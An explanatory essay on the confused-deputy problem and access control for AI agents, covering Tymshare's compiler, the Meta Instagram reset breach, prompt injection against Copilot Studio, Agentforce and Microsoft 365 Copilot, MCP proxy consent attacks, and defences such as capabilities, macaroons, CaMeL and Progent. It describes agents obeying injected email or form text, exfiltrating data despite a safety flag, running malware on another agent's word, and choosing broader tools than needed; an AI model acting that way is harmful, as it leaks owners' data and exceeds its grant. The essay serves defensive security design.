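Tymshare's fix was a new command that let a program "switch hats", or select which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler tried to open BILL on the customer's authority, the operating system would refuse. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

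### The conditions for confusion

In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list discussion started by Miller (2026), Alan Karp, co-author of the 2010 paper on transitive access, defined the term: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." This also describes plenty of useful software, such as a bank's website that uses the bank's access to its records to look up whichever account a customer names. The harm comes when the person naming the resource has no right to it and neither the program nor the service behind it checks.

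Ambient authority makes that check easy to miss. A program with ambient authority requests a resource by name, and the system grants the request if any of the program's rights allows it. The home files licence was a good reason for Tymshare's operating system to let the compiler write its statistics, but the system also accepted it as a reason to let a customer write to BILL, which it should not have done.

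Karp complains that people often treat the confused deputy as a bug in the program that they could fix by cleaning its inputs or cutting its permissions. Karp says minimising permissions has nothing to do with the problem. That seems a little strong, since a narrower licence would have limited the damage at Tymshare, but the compiler would still have been confused about STAT.

Researchers later studied how common the problem was on phones. Android apps had to ask the user for permission to use things like the phone's location, but one app could also ask another to do something for it. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Permission Re-Delegation*, examined 872 Android apps. More than a third held permissions for sensitive resources and also accepted requests from other apps, which put them at risk of lending out those permissions. Many of these apps may have properly checked which apps were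 making the requests, but the researchers also built working attacks that used 15 flaws in five of the phone's own system apps.

They proposed having the phone temporarily reduce an app's permissions when a less privileged app sent it a request. This stopped the attacks they had found. The same idea would have protected BILL at Tymshare, but would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, because the customer who ran it had no right to write to STAT. A deputy often needs to use both its own rights and its requester's in the same job.

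### Asking an agent for something only it may do

An AI agent can become a confused deputy just by doing what somebody asks, even if the request contains no hidden instruction. If the freight company's agent uses a standing account for the manufacturer's orders, another customer that competes with the manufacturer could ask when the manufacturer's goods will ship, and the agent would look it up even though that customer shouldn't get an answer.

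Something similar happened on a large scale at Meta in 2026. Meta had an AI-assisted support tool that could send password reset links to people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system didn't properly check whether the email address a person gave belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore have a reset link for somebody else's account sent to themselves.

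The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the breach from 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta calls the total an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official. Accounts that required a second proof of identity at login were much safer, and the hackers said their method failed on those accounts.

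Krebs on Security described people tricking the chatbot. Meta says the tool "worked properly" and blames a separate piece of code. Meta has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug instead of its AI, but its explanation makes the case look more like Hardy's compiler. The tool could start a reset for any account, the stranger named the account, and the software that should have compared the email addresses didn't do so.

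Meta disabled the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and promised to fix the check before bringing the tool back. Fixing the check is probably the right repair on either version of events. Ordinary code that compares two addresses will block a stranger however persuasive the stranger is, whereas a stricter chatbot would do so only most of the time.

### Text that redirects an agent

With prompt injection, the person who benefits may never talk to the agent. An outsider can email an employee without having any right to read the employee's files. If the employee's AI assistant reads the email and treats part of it as an instruction, the outsider gets some use of the assistant's access.

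Surapani and colleagues describe this as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains the user's authority. They point out that the assistant needs permission to read the inbox, and that strangers can leave text there.

The compiler in Hardy's case followed its code exactly, while a model that obeys an email has mistaken the email's text for instructions. A model that never made this mistake would be immune to prompt injection, but it could still answer the competitor's question about the shipping date.

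The security company Capsule found that an outsider could type text into a web form and have an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio treat it as an instruction, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). In Capsule's tests, the agent then sent data to an outside party even though a safety mechanism had flagged the request. Capsule found a similar weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product.

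Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-21520. The flaw's record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and states that an attacker needed no account and no action by the victim. Two days after Microsoft published the record in January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. The case shows that an attack was possible and fairly easy, but not that anyone lost data outside a test.

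The record classifies the flaw as "command injection", a much older type of attack in which special characters turn data into a command. Software can usually prevent such attacks by removing or neutralising those characters. Ordinary English has no such set of characters to filter, since nearly any sentence could serve as an instruction in the right context. Microsoft could block the route that Capsule found, but it couldn't block all the others with a list of dangerous words.

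On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak data through prompt injection. All three were "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products and so benefits from publicity about such flaws. Still, the findings matter because Copilot is one of the most widely used AI assistants in business, and Microsoft had had about a year's warning from EchoLeak, an earlier zero-click flaw in the same product.

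### Taking another agent's word

An agent may also assume that another agent has already checked the request. Suppose the supplier's assistant tells the freight company's agent that the planner has approved a new delivery address. The freight company's agent can confirm that the message came from the assistant, but not that the planner approved the address. The assistant may be passing on an instruction it read in a document.

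*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would run malicious software on the computer they worked on. The agents received the same kind of instruction directly, in a retrieved document, or through another agent. In the first version of the study, 7 of 17 models complied when a person gave the instruction directly, and 14 complied when it came from another agent, including some that had refused the person.

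That gap nearly disappeared in a later version, where 17 of 18 models complied with the direct instruction and all 18 complied with the other agent, so it's unclear how much extra trust models place in one another. The study still showed that a second agent offered little protection as a checkpoint. AI companies have since replaced most of these models, and newer ones may well refuse more often.

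### Why a valid credential does not settle the matter

In each of these cases, the agent's credential can be perfectly genuine.

| What happens | What the credential shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger asks a support tool to reset an account | The tool may start resets | Whether the stranger owns the account |
| An email redirects an employee's assistant | The assistant may read the employee's files | Whether the employee wants them sent anywhere |
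| The supplier's assistant reports an approval | The message came from the supplier's assistant | Whether the planner approved the change |

Surapani and colleagues explain this as the difference between authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action for a particular person. An agent can pass every authentication check and still not be authorised to do what it is trying to do.

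Using the requester's identity helps with some of these problems. If the freight company's agent had to exchange its token for one that represented the person asking, the competitor's employee would be denied access. But this wouldn't protect the employee whose assistant has read a malicious email, because that employee is allowed to read the files and a token in their name would pass every check.

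People can knowingly misuse access in the same way, like the deputy who searches a license plate database for a federal officer and understands exactly what the officer wants. An AI agent often has less information than the deputy, and the service it calls has even less.

### Consent given to one client and used by another

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy problem in MCP proxy servers, which connect agents to another company's service. The problem can arise without a language model misreading anything. If a proxy gives agents access to an online document store, for example, it uses the same client identity with the store for every agent's requests.

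The planner connects her assistant to the document store through the proxy. The store shows her a consent page, she agrees, and the store leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy. Later, an attacker registers a different client with the same proxy and gets her to follow a link. The new request also reaches the store through the proxy, and her browser still has the cookie, so the store skips the consent page. The proxy then sends an authorisation code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token that gives access to her documents.

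The attacker exploited a mismatch: the planner approved her assistant, but the store recorded an approval of the proxy. The attack requires four conditions: the proxy uses one fixed identity with the store, it lets new clients register themselves, the store records consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't obtain separate consent for each client.

The proxy's operator controls the last of these, so the guidance focuses on it. The proxy must keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and must show its own consent page before it sends anyone to the document store. That page must name the client, the access it requests and the address that will receive the result. The planner would then see an unfamiliar name, though she might still click "agree".

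Proxies that still support the automatic registration that MCP deprecated in July remain exposed.

A related confusion arises when a server accepts a token that was meant for a different server. For example, the planner might give a route-planning service a token for reading maps, issued by the same login system that issues tokens for the manufacturer's order server. If the order server checks only that the token is genuine and has the planner's name on it, the route-planning company could use the token to read her orders, even though she agreed only to let the company plan routes.

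The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prevents this by requiring servers to reject tokens meant for another service. It also bans servers from forwarding tokens, because the next service may treat the token as already checked, and its logs may show the wrong source. MCP notes that naming the intended server in a token request ties the token to that server only if the authorisation server supports the feature.

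### Making the request carry its own right

Hardy proposed giving the compiler capabilities instead of file names. Tymshare would give it a capability to use when writing statistics to STAT, and the customer would supply another to use when writing debugging output to the customer's chosen file. Knowing the name BILL would not let a customer send output to that file, because the customer had no capability for it to give the compiler. Someone with proper access to a file in SYSX could still have output sent to it.

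This means the compiler doesn't have to check which files are sensitive or what rights the customer has. Karp notes that in some settings a deputy would break the rules, or even a law such as the US health-privacy law HIPAA, by learning its requester's permissions.

Miller and colleagues distinguish access lists from capabilities by the direction of the link between program and resource. With access lists, each resource has a list of who may use it, and a program refers to the resource by a separate name that anyone might learn. A capability points from the program to the resource, so the program doesn't need a separate name for it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that access lists can't have it.

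*ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) goes further and argues that access lists cannot make correct decisions when an interaction has more than two principals, because they lose necessary information as messages pass from one principal to the next. Suppose Hardy's compiler asks to write to STAT. The operating system should agree if the compiler is recording statistics, but refuse if a customer has named STAT as the debugging file. The sender, file and operation are the same in both cases, so any rule based on those facts will give the same answer to both requests and get one of them wrong.

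The three principals are Tymshare, the customer and the compiler. The argument matters most when none of them fully trusts the others. If every customer were honest, none would name STAT as a debugging file, and the operating system could safely grant every request.

If the compiler added the missing information to its request, it would have to state, for each file, whether it is acting for itself or for the customer, which returns to Hardy's idea of hats. In the 2026 discussion, Karp pointed to digital certificates that list both the resource and the permissions, and Miller answered that these were capabilities, or close enough. Part of the disagreement is evidently about what to call a system that has added the right information.

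A company that wants to use capabilities with AI agents faces a practical problem, since most business software already runs on accounts and access lists. Hardy warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes gave systems the disadvantages of both. Hardy worked for Key Logic, which made a capability-based operating system, and so had a product to promote, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on that product.

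### What capabilities leave unsolved

Hardy's compiler would use the right capability because a programmer had already matched each capability to its file. A language model makes that kind of choice as it works, and the text it has just read can affect the choice.

Suppose two suppliers each give the freight company's agent a capability for one order. The agent reads the first supplier's order, which contains hidden text telling it to attach the second supplier's order to its reply. The attack succeeds without any stolen name or standing account, because the agent already holds valid capabilities for both orders and uses the wrong one. The freight company could prevent this by starting a fresh agent for each supplier, unless a job required both orders.

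Data is also difficult to control, because an agent that has read an order can repeat the contents to anyone it can write to. Miller and colleagues show that a capability can pass only between parties who already have some connection, so an owner can confine a program by giving it no connection to the outside. This works well for a program that does calculations, but not for an agent that arranges deliveries, because it has to write to carriers.

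Many developers have trained models to ignore injected instructions or added filters that look for them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such defences will still stop many careless attackers, but an owner with valuable data should expect some attackers to take more care.

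### Separating the plan from the data

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey malicious instructions, and to limit the harm this can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). It builds on software developer Simon Willison's proposal to use two models, only one of which sees untrusted material.

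Suppose the planner writes, "Email the delivery dates for the late order to the carrier named in the file." CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A *privileged* model reads the planner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the order, extracts the dates and the carrier's address, and sends the email.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the order and returns the dates and the address. It has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.
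3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares these labels with the owner's security rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the planner.

If the order contains a hidden instruction to send the price list to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no step for sending a price list and the model that wrote the program never received the instruction.

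The labels deal with a subtler attack, in which hidden text could cause the quarantined model to return a false address for the carrier. The program would then run as planned but email the dates to the wrong person. Because the label records that the address came from the order file, a rule could require the planner to confirm it. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they describe what may be done with a piece of data, whereas Hardy's capabilities give their holder permission to do something.

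Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Its model calls also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

These drawbacks seem tolerable for an agent that looks up orders and sends emails, but they grow when the agent can't plan without seeing the data. If the planner's instruction is "do whatever the customer asks in this email", the privileged model can't determine what program to write. Agents that operate ordinary desktop software have this problem constantly, since they normally look at the screen before deciding where to click.

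Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to adapt the design to such agents. Their planner writes out the whole task in advance, with branches for the different things that might appear on the screen. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, this kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models. An attacker could still alter what appeared on the screen to push the agent down a branch meant for another situation, and they found that they needed further defences against this.

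CaMeL's guarantee is only as good as the owner's rules. If the manufacturer allows order data to go to any carrier, the software will let it go to a carrier that shares it with others. Requiring the planner to approve every email would be safer at first, but after fifty approvals in a day she would probably no longer be reading them. If a delivery note gives a false date, the quarantined model can report that date to the planner without breaking any rule.

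## Limiting the access passed on at each step

An owner can limit how much harm any agent in a chain could do, which matters because it can't count on every agent to ignore hidden instructions and refuse improper requests. The basic rule, called *attenuation*, is that a delegated grant may be narrower than the grant it came from, but never wider. Software can enforce this rule quite easily. Choosing limits that fit the task is harder, as is keeping them intact when a request moves between systems.

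### Intersections and unions

Suppose the manufacturer has ten open orders. The supplier's planner may read orders 1 to 6, the supplier's assistant may read 4 to 8, and the freight company's agent may read 5 to 10.

Let Sᵢ be the set of orders that the party at hop i may read. A properly limited chain can use only the orders in every set, the intersection S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃. The planner and the assistant may both read orders 4, 5 and 6, but the freight company's agent may read only 5 and 6 of these, so the planner's request can reach only those two. If the agents instead use their own standing accounts and answer any request, she can reach the union S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₃, which is all ten orders, including four she has no right to read.

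Adding a party can shrink the intersection of permissions but never enlarge it, so a long chain that follows the rule at every hop is very restrictive. If no hop follows the rule, a long chain is very permissive, because the union can only grow as parties join. If a customs broker's agent that may read only orders 9 and 10 joins the chain, the intersection is empty and the chain can't answer questions about any order. Whoever runs the chain may well give one of the agents a broad standing account to get it working again.

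Real grants cover more than a list of orders. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as four sets: the permitted resources R, the permitted types of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and a set X of actions that nobody may combine. When one scope passes through another, the result is

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Each step narrows the permissions passed on and adds to the prohibitions. If the manufacturer forbids reading an order and then emailing an outsider, and the supplier forbids reading an order and then changing its delivery date, the freight company's agent is bound by both prohibitions. These rules apply to types of action rather than individual actions, so if "send" covers both a reply to the planner and an email to a stranger, the software can't allow one and forbid the other.

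### Tools for narrowing a grant

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets a client replace a single label such as "orders:read" with a structured description of the access it wants. For the planner's question, the description might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "order_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["weight", "delivery_date"],
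  "identifier": "order-6"
}
```

Only the "type" field is required. It determines what the other fields mean, so the manufacturer and its partners must first agree on a definition of "order_access". Surapani and colleagues think the token's format was always a smaller problem than connecting a request in ordinary language, and the agent's decisions along the way, to something a service can enforce.

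With a structured request, the client has to go to the authorisation server for each narrower token. A *macaroon* is a token that any holder can narrow without asking anyone. It relies on a keyed hash, a function H that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. A chain of conditions might build up as follows:

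1. The manufacturer has a secret key K. It writes "supplier grant 17" and computes the code s₀ = H(K, "supplier grant 17").
2. It adds the condition "operation = read" and computes s₁ = H(s₀, "operation = read"). It gives the supplier's assistant the text and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The assistant adds "order = 6", computes s₂ = H(s₁, "order = 6"), and gives the freight company's agent the text and s₂.
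4. The freight company's agent adds "before 5 p.m. today", computes s₃ in the same way, and presents the result to the order server.

The server knows K, so it can repeat the calculation. It accepts the macaroon if the result matches s₃ and every condition is true, which automatically limits access to the intersection of the conditions. The freight company's agent can't remove "order = 6", because it would need s₁ to compute a valid code without that condition, and it can't recover s₁ from s₂. The agent could add "order = 7", but no order is both 6 and 7, so the macaroon would become useless.

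Surapani and colleagues point out that the server has to understand every condition. A thief could also use the macaroon unless one of the conditions ties it to a particular holder. The assistant still has its own, broader macaroon, and the mathematics doesn't prevent it from passing that one on instead of the narrow one. Zhou and Zhang describe a 2026 system, CAPMAS, in which a language model chooses the scope and a macaroon stops later agents from widening it.

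An owner can also limit the length of the delegation chain. In *Overlaying Governance*, a limit of K = 0 means the agent may not delegate at all, and K = 1 allows one further hop. A depth limit is simple to understand, but it doesn't depend on who receives the access, so one hop to an established freight company counts the same as one hop to an unknown agent online.

Structured requests, macaroons and depth limits all control access to the order server, but not what happens to copies of its data. An older rule for copies, *originator control*, requires a recipient to get the source's consent before sharing the information further. US intelligence agencies mark documents "ORCON" when the rule applies. Under this rule, the supplier's assistant would have to ask the manufacturer before sending pages of an order to the freight company, which would also need the manufacturer's consent before sending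 them to a customs broker. The plate-reader memoranda in the DEA's network do nearly the opposite by giving consent to later sharing in advance.

Originator control would give the manufacturer a say over recipients it has no agreement with. But somebody at the manufacturer would have to answer each request, which might delay the shipment. Software can enforce the rule only in systems that recognise the marking. Outside those systems, such as when somebody could read the page aloud over the phone, the rule depends on people keeping a promise.

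### Choosing the scope

When the planner asks whether part of a late order could go by air, someone or something has to work out which permissions the agent needs to answer her. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an optimisation problem. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it wants to make. Ordinary software looks up which OAuth scopes would allow each call and finds the combination that covers them all with the smallest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of different calls it allows. The user approves any scope the agent lacks once, for the session or permanently, and the software blocks every call outside the approved scopes.

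The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, using requests made up by a language model. For comparison, they gave the same plans to five language models and asked each to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the best answer 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%. On tasks that used several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than necessary on average, and Qwen 3's allowed more than twice the necessary number. Newer models would probably do better, but the software added only 1–6% to the running time, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

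The same software found that six of the nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors the researchers checked requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only functions, which needed permission for only 32 operations, but it requested permission for 50, including ones that change or delete emails. The companies may have fixed this since December 2025.

MiniScope covers a single agent and assumes that users approve requests sensibly and that services behave as documented. It does not stop a hidden instruction that needs only an approved scope. Its cost formula is also crude because it counts operations without accounting for how sensitive the data is. For example, Google Calendar's scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events allow the same operations, so MiniScope treats them as equivalent.

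Sometimes no single grant is the narrowest. For example, permission to read every field of one order and permission to read one field of every order each reveal something the other doesn't. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between such grants, and that its creators don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the details of each tool call an agent makes, as well as the type of call. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, somebody has to approve them; otherwise, they take effect automatically.

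In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. At first the agent may only look up that email, which contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack. The agent needs more tools for this, so expanding its access requires approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, a new rule limits its posts to that name. This rule takes effect immediately because it only narrows access. One of the recent messages contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model that writes the rules may be misled into allowing this, but the solver will still flag the new rule as an expansion.

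Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which was also used to test CaMeL, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent.

In these tests, however, the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low figures therefore show that GPT-4o wrote good rules, but they provide little evidence about the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

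Progent assumes the user's own request is honest, and it can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. The AgentDojo tests also let agents use non-sensitive read-only tools freely. This is reasonable if the main danger is a fraudulent payment, but the manufacturer is mostly worried about who reads its orders.

Another approach is for the authorisation server to compare the scopes an agent requests with a description of its task. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, a dataset created to test this because no suitable data existed. It contains requests that suit the task and requests that don't. The paper reports that language models showed promise at the matching but had limitations, particularly when a task needed many scopes. The server also needs a true description of the task, which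 may come from the agent requesting access.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose in *PAuth* to do away with separate scopes. They object that OAuth gives an agent permission to "transfer" when the user's task requires only a transfer of $100 to Bob. In their system, submitting a task authorises only what is necessary to carry it out faithfully. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to move a quarter of a bank balance to another account. No fixed scope can express this, because the amount depends on the balance at the time. But people's instructions are often vague. Surapani and colleagues warn that an instruction may be turned into permissions in several ways, and that somebody who manipulates the instruction could get more access than the user intended.

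The framework in *Overlaying Governance*, which checks each request against its current graph of delegations, gives an agent access only if three conditions hold:

- some person has permission to use the resource;
- a chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent;
- the agent has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

Ibrahim and Li of Huawei, who created the framework, prove that no agent can get access unless these conditions are met. But the proof doesn't require the person in the first condition to be the one who made the request. If the planner and her manager both delegate to the same assistant, the assistant could pass the check for the manager's orders while working for the planner. The supplier could avoid this by giving each employee a separate agent identity.

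Ibrahim and Li tested the system's speed and memory use. They built artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relations, and compared access checks with and without the agents. The median check stayed under 7 milliseconds, although the average check took up to 2.2 times as long with the agents. The checks were still fast enough for most purposes, and memory use rose by no more than 20%. The tests did not measure how well the system resists attacks or how closely people's grants fit their tasks. The framework also assumes that every request passes through a checkpoint connected to one trusted central system. The manufacturer and the freight company don't have such a system.

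### Limits that disappear in translation

Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which a limit on access is lost even though every component works as intended. A user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the permitted content and recipient, but then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is valid and will deliver any message to any recipient.

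They express the missing requirement as a containment condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The condition is that the controls must allow only what the policy allows. They may be stricter than the policy, though this blocks some useful work. In the example, the condition fails because the controls would allow a message to Bob, which the policy doesn't allow.

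A computer can check the condition if the policy is written in a simple enough logical language, each tool's description covers everything the tool might do, and nothing can bypass the controls. The descriptions are probably the weakest part. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list the data a tool may read, where it may send that data and what it may change. But a supplier can update a tool to forward data to another company without changing the tool's name or the inputs it accepts. The old contract would then be wrong, but every check based on it would still pass.

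In the order example, a limit could disappear in several places. The manufacturer might allow the freight company to use the weight of order 6 to plan one shipment, but the narrowest permission the manufacturer's authorisation server offers might be "orders:read". The freight company might then describe the job to a customs broker's agent in a sentence that leaves out the restriction.

### Limits on totals and combinations

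An attenuation check compares each grant with the one it came from, so it can fail to enforce a limit on the total. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates the job to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Neither grant is wider than the original, but together the agents can buy two items. A macaroon with the condition "at most one purchase" would have the same problem if both agents had copies, unless the shop kept count.

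The agents need a shared record of how much of the limit remains. An agent reserves each item in the record before buying it. The software has to check what remains and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item allowed at the same moment.

Retries can also break the limit. If a purchase request times out, the shop may or may not have completed it. Conventional software often handles this by giving each purchase a fixed identifier, so the shop can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. An AI agent may instead respond to the timeout by trying another shop or splitting the order, and the new request won't have the old identifier. Until somebody finds out whether the first request went through, it is safest to count the item as bought, even though this may delay a purchase that still needs to be made. When the agents belong to different companies,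 the companies also have to agree on who keeps the record of what has been bought.

Agents can also learn restricted information by combining what each is allowed to see. Suppose one agent is allowed to see the total weight of this week's shipments, which is 940 kilograms. Another is allowed to see the weight of every order except a confidential one, and those add up to 610 kilograms. If the agents share these totals, they can work out that the confidential order weighs 330 kilograms, although neither was allowed to see that weight.

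Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone could learn a protected fact from a series of harmless queries. They note that the traditional remedies, such as adding random noise to the answers, don't work well for agents that draw on many different tools. Agents also make the problem more likely because people use them to combine information.

One response is to ban dangerous combinations, as *Bounded Agents* does with its set X. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* also uses a list of forbidden combinations, along with a maximum set of permissions for each role and a program that classifies the current task. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for risky combinations across a company's agents at the design stage. All three approaches require somebody to recognise that a combination is dangerous,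 and the software must have information about both halves of it. If one agent belongs to the supplier and the other to the freight company, each company's software may have information about only one half.

### The plan determines the access

MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions for the plan it receives, but that plan may be needlessly intrusive. The freight company's agent could answer the planner's question by reading the weight of one order, or by sending every open order to an outside analysis service. The second plan needs permission to read and transmit all the orders, so even a perfect solver would allow it. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access it needs, has to begin with the choice of plan.

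Zhou and Zhang recommend that an agent first look for an adequate plan that requires only the permissions it already has, and ask for more access only if it can't find one. Some plans are hard to compare, since one may need sensitive files on the company's own machines while another sends less sensitive data to an outsider. In those cases, they suggest showing the alternatives and what each would expose.

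Agents don't reliably choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough for the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents with 544 scenarios of this kind. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. The paper argues that agents need to take permissions into account while they plan, instead of finding out about a limit when a call fails.

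Training may help too. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to give its sub-agents narrower access. In one example, it had to decide whether satellite images justified a reported boundary change, and it divided the work between an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each one access to fewer files and tools than the original model had, and still completed the task. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration.

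The agent that picks the plan also tends to work for someone other than the data's owner. The supplier wants a quick answer, while the manufacturer bears most of the risk if its orders end up with an analysis company. An agent trained to respect its user's limits might still be careless with the limits the manufacturer has set.

### The case for broader grants

Narrow grants sometimes block legitimate work. In the MiniScope tests, language models occasionally chose scopes too narrow for the task, most often with Outlook, where the scope names were misleading.

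Narrower permissions also lead to more approval requests. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users would have to confirm between 18% and 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were. Progent's figure of 6% isn't comparable, because it is a share of rule changes rather than of user requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who tire of the requests may tell the system to remember their approval. A user who clicks "always allow" every time soon stops seeing requests, because the agent has built up broad access one approval at a time.

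Narrowing a grant also does little to control what the recipient uses the access for. A structured request could include a field for the purpose, but the order server would receive the same read request whether the freight company wanted the weight of order 6 to book a flight or to negotiate its prices.

A broader grant makes most sense when nobody can know in advance what the task will involve. An agent investigating why deliveries keep arriving late may have to look through orders, carrier messages and warehouse records before it can tell which ones matter. If it has to ask permission to open each folder, the planner who assigned the task may save little time by delegating it. When all the records belong to one company and she is already allowed to read them, it seems reasonable to let the agent read them too.

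Zhou and Zhang propose granting access in stages. The agent first gets limited access to explore. It uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits its current grant, and if it needs more access, it makes a specific request that the user can judge. One approval can cover several calls that carry out the same decision, so the user is interrupted less often.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a stricter version for coding agents. The system predicts what access a task will need and sets a ceiling before the agent reads any of the project's files, so text hidden in the files can't influence the ceiling. Any access given to sub-agents must fall within that ceiling. If the prediction is too low, the agent can't finish some legitimate tasks.

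Granting access in stages protects better against unwanted actions than against onward sharing, because an agent generally explores by reading. By the time the freight company's agent asks permission to contact a carrier, it may already have read every open order. The manufacturer could reduce this risk by first showing agents only order numbers and delivery status, then releasing an order's contents once an agent shows that it needs them.

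## Withdrawing access that has already been passed on

Suppose the manufacturer falls out with the supplier and wants to end the supplier's access to the orders. The manufacturer can remove the supplier's own permission with one command. But the supplier may already have given access to a freight company, an auditor and several AI agents, and some of these may also have permission from somebody else. The manufacturer has to work out which of them should lose access too, and then make sure they stop using it.

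### Recursive revocation

Database designers dealt with the first of these problems in the 1970s. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, described a scheme for System R, an IBM database. A table's creator could let other users read it, and could also give them a "grant option" to pass that right on. Anyone could later revoke a grant they had made. The database then had to end up as if that grant had never happened, so the system also revoked any later grants that depended on it. This is called *recursive revocation*.

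Suppose the manufacturer's order table has these grants, each of which lets the recipient read the orders and pass the right on:

| Date | Granted by | Granted to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Manufacturer | Supplier |
| 3 March | Supplier | Freight company |
| 5 March | Supplier | Auditor |
| 8 March | Freight company | Warehouse |
| 10 March | Manufacturer | Customs broker |
| 12 March | Customs broker | Freight company |

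On 1 April, the manufacturer revokes the supplier's grant. The auditor loses access because its only grant came from the supplier. The freight company loses the supplier's grant too, but it can still read the orders because it has an independent grant from the customs broker.

The warehouse loses access because the freight company made its grant on 8 March, before its remaining right began on 12 March. Without the supplier, the freight company would have had nothing to pass on then.

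The dates let the system detect when a right that came back to the supplier depended on the one the manufacturer is revoking. Under a simpler rule that let anyone with another grant keep their access, the freight company could protect the supplier by granting the right back to it. After the manufacturer's revocation, each would still seem to have a source of access because it had a grant from the other.

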